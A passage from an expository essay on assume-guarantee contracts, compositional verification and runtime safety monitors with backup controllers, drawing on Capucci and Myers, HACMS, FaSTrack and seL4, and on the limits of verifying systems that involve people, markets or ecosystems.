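Engineers can verify parts at the same level of a large system separately if each part has a contract, which guarantees its behaviour as long as its neighbours meet their own contracts. For example, the tank's controller might guarantee that the pressure stays below 8 bar if the supply line delivers no more than a set flow, while the supply line's regulator guarantees that the flow stays within that limit if the tank pressure is below 8 bar.

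The argument avoids circularity by induction over time. If both promises hold now, each part receives acceptable inputs, so both hold one step later. So if both hold at the start, they hold at every step.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give this reasoning a general form, with funding from ARIA. A component has a state *s*, an input *i*, a next state *u*(*s*, *i*) and an output *v*(*s*). It meets its contract if

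- *s* safe and *i* acceptable imply that *u*(*s*, *i*) is safe
- *s* safe implies that *v*(*s*) is as promised.

Under one of their rules, a wiring diagram joins certified components into a certified whole if the components' guarantees, together with the assumptions about the outside world, imply everything that each component assumes. Under another rule, which works between levels, if a coarse machine summarises a detailed one and has a certificate, the detailed machine gets a certificate too. A state of the detailed machine counts as safe when its summary is safe.

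Together these rules are part of the common language Dalrymple wanted for world models. But the rule between levels has no error term, so it applies only when the coarse machine follows the detailed one exactly, as bits do when voltages stay within their margins. It doesn't cover a gas model whose pressure is off by a tenth of a bar.

Capucci and Myers also treat systems that settle to an equilibrium. Each connection uses up some of a quantity they call slack, and the whole system is provably stable only if enough slack remains. A loop of two components shows why this check is necessary. If each component's error is at most 0.1 plus half the other's, neither error exceeds 0.2. If the factor is 1.1 instead of one half, both components can stay within their bounds while the errors grow without limit.

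Capucci and Myers leave practical tools to future work, but engineers already use simpler contracts. The HACMS researchers attached contracts to a model of the quadcopter's design and used a program called AGREE to check that they fit together. If verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, using contracts to split a system into ten equal parts could at best cut that effort to a tenth. Heiser warns that the real saving is smaller, and that seL4 has too many interdependent functions to split this way.

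### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

No one can prove that a sensor will never fail or that the wind will never exceed its stated limit, so a monitor checks whether such assumptions hold now and hands control to a simpler backup controller if one doesn't. Ammann's plan for physical systems is to certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup as one unit. The proof relies mostly on the monitor and the backup, so the main controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

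The HACMS researchers built a monitor of this kind for the helicopter. It overrides all other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area, and seL4 protects the monitor from tampering. In a final demonstration, malicious software could not make the helicopter leave the area, whether a disloyal maintenance worker loaded it or it arrived on a camera. FaSTrack similarly lets any controller steer while the tracking error is small, and the controller with the guarantee takes over when the error nears its bound.

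A monitor has to act early enough for the backup to succeed. Suppose a tank's pressure can rise by at most 0.05 bar per second, the monitor reads the gauge once a second, the gauge may be wrong by 0.1 bar, and the emergency vent takes four seconds to open. The pressure can rise by 0.25 bar in the five seconds before the vent works, so to stay within a 10 bar limit the monitor must act when the gauge reads 10 − 0.1 − 0.25 = 9.65 bar. Normal operation, at 6 bar, is well below that threshold.

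If a reaction in the tank can raise the pressure by 1 bar per second, the same calculation gives 4.9 bar. The monitor would have to open the vent during normal operation, and if it waited for a clear sign of trouble, it would act too late. So even with a monitor, someone has to model the system well enough to bound how fast things can go wrong, though this is often easier than predicting what will happen.

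For moving robots, the same limit is a minimum sensing distance. In FaSTrack, if the planning model can stop instantly, the robot must be able to see obstacles at a distance of at least the error bound plus how far the planner can move in one step. The robot may be unable to avoid an obstacle that it first sees at a shorter distance.

Some harms occur without a warning that a monitor could use. If a secret leaks through timing, a backup controller can't undo the leak, and a pressure gauge can't detect a crack in a weld. A monitor that shares memory with the main controller could also fail because of the same flipped bits.

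### Can people design everything this way?

The successes have much in common. Gates and tracking controllers shrink errors instead of passing them on, and designers leave a margin larger than the errors that remain. Each guarantee applies only in a narrow domain, such as one processor core or wind below a stated speed. The systems also permit few actions. A program can affect seL4 only through a short list of requests, and FaSTrack's planner has a speed limit.

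Engineers created most of these conditions deliberately. Fisher and colleagues recommend writing a program and its proof together, rather than verifying existing code, so that programmers can choose whatever is easier to prove. Heiser describes LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, in which designers fix every module and its permitted connections in advance. Its driver for one network device has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux version. At least for software and small machines, the evidence therefore strongly supports Omohundro's advice to concentrate on infrastructure designed from the start to be verifiable.

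One objection is that nobody designed people, ecosystems or economies, and nobody can rebuild them with noise margins. A logic gate suppresses small errors, but an epidemic can amplify them because each infection can cause several more. In an ecosystem, a small change in one species can spread through many others. People also respond to forecasts about them, so publishing a model of an economy can make it wrong.

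Designers can sometimes avoid modelling such systems by restricting the connection to them. The helicopter's monitor did not depend on a theory of why a maintenance worker might turn disloyal. It kept the aircraft inside its area whatever software the worker loaded into the unprotected part. This is Knightian uncertainty in practice, and the bound stays tight because the worker's choices can affect the flight only through a narrow interface.

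But the proof then covers only the aircraft's position, not harm to people. An aircraft inside its permitted area can still spy on someone or drop something. To extend the proof to harm, the designers need either an area with nobody in it or a model of the people there. An empty area is often possible for a tank, because a plant can stand well away from houses. It isn't possible for an AI system that advises a central bank or writes messages to millions of people, because such a system acts only through people.

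Partial redesign is possible even in markets and epidemics. Stock exchanges pause trading when prices fall too fast, and health authorities isolate the sick. Like a monitor with a backup controller, these measures slow a process and give people time to respond. But nobody has proved a limit on the damage, because nobody has a bound on how fast a panic can spread or on what traders will do when the market reopens.
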